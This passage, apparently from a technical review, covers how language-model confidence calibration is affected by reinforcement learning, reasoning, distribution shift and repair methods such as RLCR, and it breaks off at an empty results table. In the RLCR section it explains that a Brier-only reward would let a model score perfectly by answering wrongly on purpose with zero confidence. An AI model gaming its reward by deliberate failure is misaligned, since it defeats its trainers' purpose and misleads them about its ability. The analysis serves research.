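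The rate no longer depends on the forecast *q*. For an event with a frequency of 70%, it is 0.4/*s* at every forecast, so training keeps pushing the forecast up, even past 70%. The division has made the upward and downward pushes equally strong, so the more frequent outcome determines the direction. They balance only at *p* = 0.5. The same calculation gives the same result for a reward based on the Brier score, and the simulations showed a similar bias there. The bias is small when forecasts are still spread over the whole range, and it grows as they move closer together.

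The experiments match this prediction. In the first, a minimal model learned to forecast events in 20 categories, each with a random frequency between 0 and 1. Trained with GRPO, it forecast 99%, the highest available value, for every category with a frequency above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every category below. Since the frequencies above 50% average about 75%, the expected calibration error (ECE) should be about 0.24, and it was 0.239. With PPO, RLOO or a version of GRPO without the division, the error was 0.005 or less.

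In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, forecast whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE on new genes was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 to 0.040 with the other three methods. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at 67 or 68%, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. AUROC was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.72 with the others.

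*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites this work to support its statement that models trained on verifiable rewards are systematically overconfident. However, Bereket and Leskovec used a proper reward for forecasts, not the usual reward for right answers. Removing the division fixes the problem only because their reward is highest, on average, when the model forecasts the true probability. Under a right-or-wrong reward, PPO and RLOO would also push the model towards certainty.

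### Confidence during a training run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems using GRPO with the ordinary reward. They tested it on AIME24, the 2024 exams of an American mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. The model ran in its non-thinking mode, which skips the long chain of thought. During training, its average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it ended up expressing nearly the same confidence in every answer.

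The main measure was positive calibration error, which is ECE computed only over the groups of answers whose average confidence exceeds their accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Training also made the model more accurate, which would have lowered this error if confidence had stayed the same.

The steady rise in confidence is stronger evidence than the change in calibration error, which was measured on 30 competition problems and a single model. That model had already been through post-training and was overconfident before the experiment began, so the run shows what more reasoning training does to such a model, not what the first round does to a base model. Ma and colleagues describe the quantity they tracked only as "average predicted confidence", which could mean a token probability or a stated number.

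### Reasoning models state better confidence

Released reasoning models often state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models that do not reason at length. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, using 1,000 questions from each. Every model had to work out an answer, consider how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

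The factual questions are the fairest test, because reasoning at length barely improves accuracy on them. The table shows three of the pairs, with the reasoning model second in each, on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: ECE ÷ error rate | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: ECE ÷ error rate |
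|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.46 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.15 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.45 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.68 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.49 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.46 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.62 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.33 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.53 |

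The improvement in calibration remains after dividing by the error rate, so higher accuracy does not explain it. All three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA but still better calibrated. Their calibration was far from perfect, with errors of about 0.2 to 0.3 on those questions, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. As the chain got longer, accuracy changed little. Calibration mostly improved steadily in the reasoning models but showed no consistent improvement in the non-reasoning models.

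They also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.042 with the original text. Removing the passage in which the model considered how sure it was raised ECE to 0.063. Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109, although AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The model had become too confident overall but was still less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Removing the detours, in which the model tried other answers or went back on a step, did the most harm. ECE rose to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning at all, and AUROC fell to 0.734. The model's stated confidence appears to depend on the evidence against its final answer, which is missing when the chain contains only the argument for that answer.

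### When longer thinking helps

Calibration did not reliably improve further when Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of the reasoning chain.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of two commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have risen by about 5 points, half as much as their accuracy. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, more effort increased ECE and barely raised accuracy. More effort thus seems to make these models more confident on both benchmarks, and it improves calibration only where accuracy rises faster than confidence.

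The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that deeper reasoning increases overconfidence, but it improved calibration when averaged over all five question sets. Part of the evidence for the claim comes from combining the question sets. More effort moved more answers into the highest confidence groups, while accuracy fell in some of those groups, such as the 90 to 95% group. The rest comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those is always zero, so ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But picking out such questions after the fact would make even a calibrated model look worse. If more effort solves many problems, a model has good reason to become more confident, and its confidence will also rise on some problems it still gets wrong.

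Mei and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model, and found that all four models were usually overconfident on the harder sets, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. This does not contradict Yoon and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart. Mei and colleagues did not test the non-reasoning counterparts of these models.

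Having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning reduced the calibration error of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mainly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, June 2026), a smaller study, reports that calibration is worst at a moderate amount of reasoning, but its figures are inconsistent. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions and used the prompt to vary how much the model reasoned, from none to a full solution with several approaches and a check. The table adds columns for average confidence and for the confidence gap divided by the error rate, both calculated from the study's results.

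| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Gap ÷ error rate | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.91 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.93 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.94 | 0.015 |

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because positive and negative gaps in different bins can cancel in the overall gap but not in ECE. Every ECE reported in the table is smaller than that gap, so the claimed peak at two or three sentences has no sound basis. If the accuracies and gaps are right, the model was almost certain of every answer at every setting, and reasoning reduced its overconfidence only by raising its accuracy.

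The test has other weaknesses. Only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and a model may be more likely to give a usable number when its confidence is high. Hiremath and Hiremath ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning changes that model's calibration. Neither model had undergone training that rewards long chains of thought, so the results apply only to reasoning elicited by prompting.

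### Separating training from thinking

A reasoning model is trained differently from an ordinary one and thinks longer before it answers. Most of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons change both at once. Their models were also trained in different ways, not all of which used a right-or-wrong reward. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

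Two of Yoon and colleagues' tests hold the training fixed. In one, Qwen3-32B's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 with its thinking mode on and 0.207 with it off. However, every published figure for the thinking mode is identical to that for QwQ, a different model, so one set is probably a copying error. In the other, more reliable test, the researchers gave three ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same way. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, with little change in accuracy. ECE fell less for the other two models, by 0.02 to 0.05. AUROC also rose in all three, so the examples did more than teach the models to state lower confidence. Thinking at length can therefore make stated confidence more accurate without reasoning training.

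The experiment by Ma and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the training, because the model stayed in non-thinking mode. Its confidence rose towards certainty. The two results are compatible if training narrows the range of a model's answers while long reasoning gives the model evidence about how far to trust them. On the 60/40 questions, a fully trained model would answer A every time, so its sampling confidence would be 100%. But if it considered B while reasoning and couldn't rule it out, it could still state 60% confidence in A, which would be calibrated.

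The effect of training on sampling confidence also depends on the base model's initial calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on math when they reasoned first, because their attempts scattered over many wrong answers. Training with a right-or-wrong reward concentrates those attempts, so it could improve calibration at first and then, if continued, make the model overconfident. A direct test would track a base model's sampling and stated confidence together through such training while keeping the length of its reasoning fixed, which none of these experiments did.

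## Does calibration hold when the questions change?

A model's calibration depends on which questions it is asked. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on two kinds of question, and gets 95% of the first kind right but only 65% of the second. On an even mix, 80% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. On the first kind alone it is underconfident by 15 points, and on the second kind alone it is overconfident by 15 points.

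A test on the even mix doesn't reveal this unless the tester scores the two kinds of question separately. Lowering the model's stated confidence from 80% to 65% doesn't solve the problem, because it fixes calibration on the second kind but makes the model underconfident by 30 points on the first.

### Calibration within groups

The theoretical answer is multicalibration, which means calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a fairness standard, to stop a lender from giving everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The designer chooses a family of groups in advance. Apart from small exceptions, a predictor is α-multicalibrated if, in every group *S* and at every confidence level *v*,

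$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x \in S,\ \text{confidence} = v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

In the example, a model that met this standard for both kinds of question would have to assign 95% confidence to its answers on one and 65% on the other. It would then be calibrated on any mix of the two.

The same reasoning covers more general changes. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common question *x* is in the new set than in the old one. If the right answers stay the same, then

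$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{correct} - \text{confidence}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(x)\,(\text{correct} - \text{confidence})\bigr].$$

When only the second kind arrives, *w* is 0 for the first kind and 2 for the second, and the right-hand side is ½ × 0 × 0.15 − ½ × 2 × 0.15 = −0.15. Calibration within groups keeps this average near zero if some combination of the groups reproduces *w*. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that if the right answers also change, the groups must depend on both the questions and the answers.

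Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor always exists and need not be much more complex than the rules that pick out the groups. But each group must make up some minimum share of the data, so there is no guarantee for a kind of question that never occurred in the old set. Large errors on rare kinds of questions can also be hard to see in the overall calibration error. If a kind makes up 1% of the old set, an error of 15 points on it adds at most 0.15 points to the overall figure.

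The groups must also be identifiable in advance. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the forecast is far too high for the two dry days. Nobody could have identified those days beforehand, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on them as a group.

### Damaged images and unfamiliar text

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale test of calibration under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, with every method they used to estimate confidence. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 damaged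 versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

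Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network and averaging many predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks that started training from different random weights. These networks tend to give different predictions on unfamiliar images. Ensembles stayed best calibrated on heavily damaged images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the benefit did not come from extra capacity.

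Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged images but much less well as the shift grew, because the single fitted number contains no information about the shift. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the inputs in advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and ensembles did no better than the uncorrected network. Recent models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted on clear images changed a satellite-image classifier's ECE under heavy simulated cloud from 0.400 to 0.403.

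Lower accuracy does not by itself harm calibration. If accuracy falls by ten points, overconfidence stays the same when confidence also falls by ten points, but grows by ten points when confidence doesn't change.

In pretrained language models, confidence partly tracks accuracy in this way. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and the similar but more thoroughly pretrained RoBERTa on three tasks, then tested each model on a second dataset for the same task. In one task, the model chose the most plausible continuation of a scene. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% on familiar scenes to 42% on the deliberately difficult HellaSwag dataset, and its ECE rose from 1.8 to 11.9 points. Since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, RoBERTa's confidence must have fallen from at least 81% to at most 54%, which is at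 least two-thirds as much as its accuracy fell. A small network without pretraining answered 32% of the HellaSwag questions correctly and had an ECE of 40 points.

Pretraining did not improve calibration on every dataset. On paraphrases from Twitter, RoBERTa's ECE was 9.6 points, compared with 8.4 for a network without pretraining. No single temperature suited both familiar and unfamiliar data. The best value for RoBERTa was 1.10 on the familiar scenes and 2.77 on HellaSwag. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain, cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSwag to 2.1 points but raised it on the familiar scenes to 8.8.

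### Language models on other tasks and in other languages

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They mainly study a correction method, which they fit on some languages or datasets and test on others. They also report the ECE of three uncorrected signals on the same tests.

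| Signal | Math in eight languages | Two math datasets | Three question-answering datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Sampling confidence (100 samples) | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The shift in these tests is between the data used to fit the correction and the data used to test it, so it cannot affect a signal that needs no fitting. Token probabilities had almost the same ECE without the shift, 0.102 on math and 0.293 on question answering. The difference between tasks is more informative, since uncorrected token probabilities had nearly three times the calibration error on general questions as on math. Zollo and colleagues also found that the calibration errors of token probabilities and stated confidence rose substantially as accuracy fell, as one would expect if confidence stayed high.

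In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how translating questions affected accuracy and confidence in 25 open models with 26 to 57 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned these models to return a probability for each option, for example when software must choose a tool or block a harmful request. Each model answered the same questions in English and in up to 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English and confidence only 1.8 points lower, but the result depended on the task.

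| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Growth in overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge | −6.5 | −3.3 | 3.2 |
| Inference | −5.8 | −2.2 | 3.6 |
| Content safety | −4.3 | −1.3 | 3.0 |

Calibration held up only on reasoning. On the other three tasks, confidence fell by at most half as much as accuracy. Some individual results were worse than these averages. On safety questions in Swahili, for example, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. This matters in practice when software accepts only answers above a fixed confidence. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, which doubles the share of errors among accepted answers.

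The true effect is probably larger. Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English questions, and accuracy on those fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.1 points on human translations. When they gave the models both versions of the same questions, accuracy was higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 comparisons.

Post-training may explain some of the unwarranted confidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning on widely used languages can significantly raise a model's confidence in languages with little training data but barely improve its accuracy in them.

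### Local and specialist knowledge

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that two models' calibration worsened more on questions about different facts than on translations of the same questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their chance of success before answering trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 new questions about regional events from Marathi news outlets. GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.195 in English, 0.205 in translation and 0.421 on the regional questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.071, 0.122 and 0.378. On the regional questions, the models' stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56.

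ECE on the regional questions fell to 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models rated their confidence after answering instead of before. Accuracy was the same for both ratings, so if the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must have dropped by 12 or 13 points. On the English trivia, ECE hardly changed between the two ratings. Kale notes that the regional questions differ from the trivia in more than locality, so lack of local knowledge may not fully explain the difference in calibration.

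*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that a model's confidence was close to useless on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level medical questions with ten options each. A statistical method could distinguish these questions from those of an easier medical exam, but it did not show which of them the model would get right. Someone with labeled examples could use that method to lower the model's average confidence on the harder questions, but this would not make the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

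Discrimination can hold when the questions change less. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on general questions, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell each time the questions became more specialized, but the AUROC remained stable.

Faulty answer keys can make a model look more overconfident on difficult question sets than it is, as Zhai and colleagues found for Humanity's Last Exam. Also, constant confidence is a fault only if accuracy changes. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) criticizes GPT-4o for not becoming less confident as clinical questions grew more ambiguous, but its accuracy stayed stable there. GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, and the added ambiguity did not make it more overconfident.

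### Facts after the training cutoff

The right answer to a question can change while its wording stays the same. Suppose a model learned in 2022 who held an office, and someone else holds it in 2026. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error here: stale recall, where the model names someone who used to hold the office, and confabulation, where it names someone who never did. High confidence in a stale answer may have been calibrated on the training data, and the question may contain no sign that the answer has changed.

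Models respond more appropriately to questions about events they have never encountered. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable events, found that accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around and after the tested models' cutoffs, and that most models refused to answer far more often. A refusal crudely expresses low confidence, so this is closer to the harmless case. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that smaller models refuse less often after their cutoff, and that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, so there may be no clear date after which its confidence should drop.

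*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' probabilities for yes-or-no events before and after their knowledge cutoffs. The models' average Brier score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24, about what a constant forecast of 50% would get, while human forecasters' scores hardly changed. This shows that the models knew less about the later events, but not necessarily that they were worse calibrated, since a forecaster who knows nothing can still be calibrated.

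### Questions without a right answer

Any direct answer to a question with a false premise is wrong, so a calibrated model would have zero confidence in it. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions, some about things that don't exist, to a model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69% of them, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model of comparable size and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, and on factual questions its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

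The usual confidence signals may not measure whether a question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probability a model assigns to its answer does not separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but a classifier trained on the model's internal activations can. Telling the models to check the premise of a question did not work, because they then disputed sound premises too.

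Reasoning models have a similar difficulty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models often show signs in their chains of thought of recognizing that a question is unanswerable, but frequently answer it anyway. Reasoning training may contribute to this, since a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for declining to answer.

Models can also overcorrect and become underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* includes multiple-choice questions that a model lacks the information to answer. The models stated 25% confidence on these, the chance level for four options, but were right far more often than that.

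### Misconceptions and model size

Common misconceptions are a special case because the training text favors the wrong answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models tend to be overconfident when their wrong answer is better known than the right one, and this holds across model sizes.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares models' stated confidence on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the right one always came first. The table shows six of the eleven models. If a model is overconfident on both sets and its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by exactly as much as its accuracy falls.

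| Model | ARC: accuracy (%) | ARC: ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy lost (points) | ECE gained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0 | 0.229 | 59.0 | 0.389 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9 | 0.043 | 69.2 | 0.211 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8 | 0.023 | 78.5 | 0.129 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8 | 0.164 | 50.7 | 0.401 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
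| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6 | 0.224 | 41.2 | 0.541 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2 | 0.068 | 67.1 | 0.262 | 22.1 | 19.4 |

The last two columns nearly match, so confidence hardly changed when the questions did. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100% on both sets. Shen points out that calibration error falls with size here because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models express more doubt.

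Other measurements on language models show no reliable benefit from size. On TruthfulQA, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports uncorrected ECEs of 0.30, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons between models of the same family and worsened in 7. Older results under shift were mixed too. Minderer and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were better calibrated, and Dan and Roth found the same for larger BERT models on several genres of text. But the wider image classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues trained were no better calibrated than the narrower ones.

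Even among models of similar size, the choice of base model can greatly affect how much calibration worsens when the questions change. In the study by Du and colleagues, models built on Qwen3.8 27B lost 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, and their overconfidence grew by 5.3 points. Models built on Gemma 4 31B lost 4.0 points of accuracy, and their overconfidence grew by 1.5 points. In both groups, confidence fell about two-thirds as much as accuracy, so the Gemma models stayed better calibrated mainly because they lost less accuracy.

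## Can calibration be trained back, and does the repair carry over to new tasks?

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, does not change the model's weights. It can correct log-odds that are all stretched by the same factor, but not distortions that differ from question to question. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows that scaling made a DPO-trained model less overconfident overall, but its most confident answers were still right less often than it predicted.

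### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Temperature scaling also needs labeled questions, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* uses the base model's probabilities instead of labels. Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so a developer can choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

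Fitting the temperature on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives A 90% while the base model gives it only 40%. Raising the temperature lowers A's probability towards 50% but never below it, so the best fit on this question is an infinite temperature. The base model's 40% is also a poor guide to how often the post-trained model is right when it picks A, since the later training may have taught it something. The method therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

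On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, this method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 9.75%, but may have done worse because there were few questions per subject, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model is a better reference than labels. The method can also work when the two models are unrelated. With the Gemma base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical exam questions fell from 21.23% to 6.99%.

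A developer can repeat this procedure on any new task without labels, provided the base model is calibrated on that task. This condition rules out problems on which the model reasons before answering, because Nakkiran and colleagues found base models underconfident on them. Selecting questions on which the two models agree also introduces a bias. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, so the base model's confidence may be slightly too low on those questions.

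### Fine-tuning on labeled answers

A deeper repair is to train the model further. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had already gone through RLHF or DPO, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. One version, calibration-aware fine-tuning, applied the next-token loss only to the letter of the right answer. Another also applied it to the text of the question and added a penalty for miscalibration. To compute the penalty, the procedure sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. The table gives averages over the four models on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

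| Repair | Same datasets: accuracy | Same datasets: ECE | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 0.174 | 0.681 | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.578 | 0.080 | 0.681 | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.600 | 0.045 | 0.728 | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers, with penalty | 0.779 | 0.083 | 0.722 | 0.075 |

Fine-tuning on answers alone gave the best calibration in both places and slightly raised accuracy. The repair carried over to ARC-Challenge, but this is a mild test because its questions have the same format as the training questions and cover similar subject matter. Temperature scaling transferred unevenly, cutting ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.085 to 0.022 for the Vicuna model but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo 2.

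The paper explains the last row with a theory of two regimes, separated by an accuracy threshold. The threshold is the highest accuracy that a given architecture and training method can reach with no calibration error. A model below it is in the *calibratable* regime and can lose its calibration error without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the *non-calibratable* regime and, by definition, must keep some calibration error to stay that accurate. The paper places models fresh from RLHF or DPO below the threshold and the heavily fine-tuned ones above it.

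The second regime is true almost by definition, and it describes what a training method can reach, not a general conflict between accuracy and calibration. A model that is right on 78% of questions could always put 78% on its chosen option, and its ECE would be zero. Nobody can compute the threshold in advance. The experiment does show that the two goals need to be trained together. With only the calibration penalty, the models fell to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Training on the question text raised accuracy by 18 points over fine-tuning on answers alone on the familiar datasets, but gave no gain on ARC-Challenge.

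#### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

*Know When You're Wrong* applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-4B, a model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. The training data covered seven tasks, from news classification to grade-school math, and included a self-evaluation version of the tasks, in which the model judges whether an answer is correct. For comparison, the paper also trained other copies of the model on the same data with further reinforcement learning (GRPO) or with DPO. It measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label. For free-form answers, it used the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer.

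| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.75 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.19 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.70 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.63 | 0.785 |

All three methods used the same questions, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The loss can explain it, because only supervised fine-tuning keeps a proper scoring rule. The model's accuracy on the grade-school math problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when it was trained on the solutions supplied with them, but rose to 94.6% when it was trained on its own correct solutions.

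The repair also made the model's confidence more useful. In one test, the model looked up a document whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before the repair, nearly all confidences were close to 0 or 100%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 70%, the model looked up 58% of the questions and gained 95% as much accuracy as it would have by looking up every question.

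These experiments don't test whether calibration carries over to new tasks, because the model was trained and tested on the same seven. The paper warns that the model's confidence may be unreliable on questions unlike the training data.

### A reward for accurate confidence

The most thorough repair changes the reward in reasoning training, so that the model never has a reason to become overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer was, and a confidence *q*. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

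$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one costs *q*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. That reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60% and 0.20 if it is 100%. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance, and stating 40% confidence, would give an expected reward of 0.16.

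The reward needs both the Brier penalty and the bonus for a right answer. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has none, so a model could get a perfect score by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues proved that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if the bonus is large enough. The logarithmic score can't, because its penalty has no limit. With a bonus of 1 and the logarithmic score, an honest 60% would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the zero for a deliberate error stated at 0%. Trying to be right would have the higher expected reward only above about 65%. A larger bonus would lower this threshold but never remove it.

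RLCR repairs only the confidence a model states, not its sampling confidence, which is how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that always answers A and states 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36. A model that gives A and B in those proportions, stating 60% confidence in A and 40% in B, averages 0.28. The reward therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, which raises its sampling confidence in A to 100% even though A is right only 60% of the time.

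#### On familiar tasks and new ones

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on either HotpotQA or math questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested each trained model on five or six sets of questions from other subjects.

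| Trained on | Method | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
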